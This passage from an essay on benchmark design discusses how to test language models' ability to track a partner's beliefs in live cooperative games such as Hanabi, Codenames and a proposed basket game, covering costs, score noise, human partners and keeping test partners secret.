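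The belief probe would go between the partner's message and the model's action. The tester asks a copy of the model two questions, "What does your partner think is in the basket?" and "What does your partner want you to bring?" The first is an ordinary false-belief question, so a wrong answer means the model has failed to track the partner's belief. If only the second answer is wrong, the model hasn't learned how this partner uses the word "basket". If both answers are right but the model brings the wrong thing, it has failed to use that information when choosing its action. Nobody could know the second answer in round 1 or just after a switch, so the tester should leave those rounds out when scoring that question.

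### What would such tests cost?

Live games need many more prompts for each independent result than static tests do. Riemer and colleagues ran at least 30 games of 100 rounds for each model, which takes at least 3,000 prompts for the moves alone, and by the last round the prompt lists 99 earlier rounds. A static test could ask 3,000 separate questions with that many prompts. In the basket game, a move and two belief probes per round would take 60 prompts for each partner. Dizdarević and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 only 100 games of Hanabi instead of 1,000 because they lacked the time and resources.

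Game scores are also noisy. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43 points in two-player Hanabi with the basic prompt, but it scored 0 in at least half of its games. In *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024), teams tried to find all their words in as few turns as possible. When GPT-4o gave the clues, the team averaged 10.58 turns with another copy of GPT-4o as the guesser and 9.81 with Gemini 1.5. Individual games varied so much that a tester would need about 900 games with each guesser to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

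Most of this variation comes from lost games, which the published averages imply were counted as 25 turns. The team with Gemini lost less often (10% of games compared with 16%) but took slightly longer when it won (8.12 turns compared with 7.83). Reporting losses and speed separately would reduce the noise and show that the two guessers have different strengths.

Recruiting people is slower than running models, but it can be fairly cheap. Slater and colleagues paid 40 people at least £7.20 each for a session of about 50 minutes, which came to about £290 before fees. Collecting the human data took a few days, compared with a few hours for all the models. The researchers also had to replace a text version of the task with a drag-and-drop one, because people did unexpectedly badly with text.

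In that study, people did the tasks alone to provide a score for comparison. Using people as partners would be harder, because every model, including those released later, would need its own games with them. Someone who has already played with one model may also treat the next one differently, so testers would need to either recruit new people each time or vary the order in which people play with the models.

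The hardest problem may be keeping the partners secret. Rocca and colleagues printed all ten of their word lists with the expected answers, so future models may well train on them. The same would happen to the two types of partner in the basket game. Dizdarević and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping their bots on a server. Entrants must register their experiment in advance, and each receives a key that works for one run of 1,000 games. The researchers also withheld about 98% of the human games they collected.

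This protects the test but makes it harder to check. Outsiders can't inspect the bots to see whether they play like people, and someone has to keep the server running for as long as the benchmark is in use. An entrant with an unlucky result can't simply rerun the test. The bots may also become less secret over time, since every entrant sees their moves in 1,000 games and could train a model to imitate them.

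Testers could also publish the program that creates the partners but keep the official test's settings secret. For the basket game, that program could combine many habits, such as calling the box "the basket" or asking for the opposite of what the partner wants on every third round. Developers could then practise on as many partners as they liked, and a model would still have to learn the habits of the ones in the official test. However, the model could do well through practice with this kind of game, so testers would also need to try it with partners from outside the program.
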